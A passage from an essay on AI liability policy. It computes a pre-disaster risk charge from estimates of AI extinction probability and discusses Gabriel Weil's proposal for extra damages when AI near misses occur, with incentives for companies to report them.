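Developers also can't pay more in damages than they are worth. If a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the world is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. Ordinary liability therefore gives it far too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

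A charge paid before the disaster could correct this in principle. If each life is valued at $1 million, much less than American regulators use, human extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, without counting future generations. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI this century, spread evenly over the years, is roughly 1 in 20,000 per year. The annual charge would therefore be about $390 billion, nearly three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

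A charge for the full danger would probably shut down frontier development even if the more optimistic forecasters were right. But if the risk were one in a million per year, the charge would be $8 billion, which the industry could pay. Governments would be arguing about the probability of catastrophe again, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Critics could also fairly say that the charge counts possible deaths but ignores any lives AI might save.

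Near misses offer a more practical starting point. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that a company should pay extra damages when a small accident shows that the company risked a much larger one, for which it could not have paid. If an AI agent caused $1 million of damage, but investigators found a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would have caused $10 billion, the extra charge would be $10 million. Investigators would still have to estimate the probability, but they could base their estimate on a real event.

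Such a charge would also give companies a reason to hide their near misses. To counter this, companies could pay half the charge for incidents they report within 48 hours and double for those they conceal.
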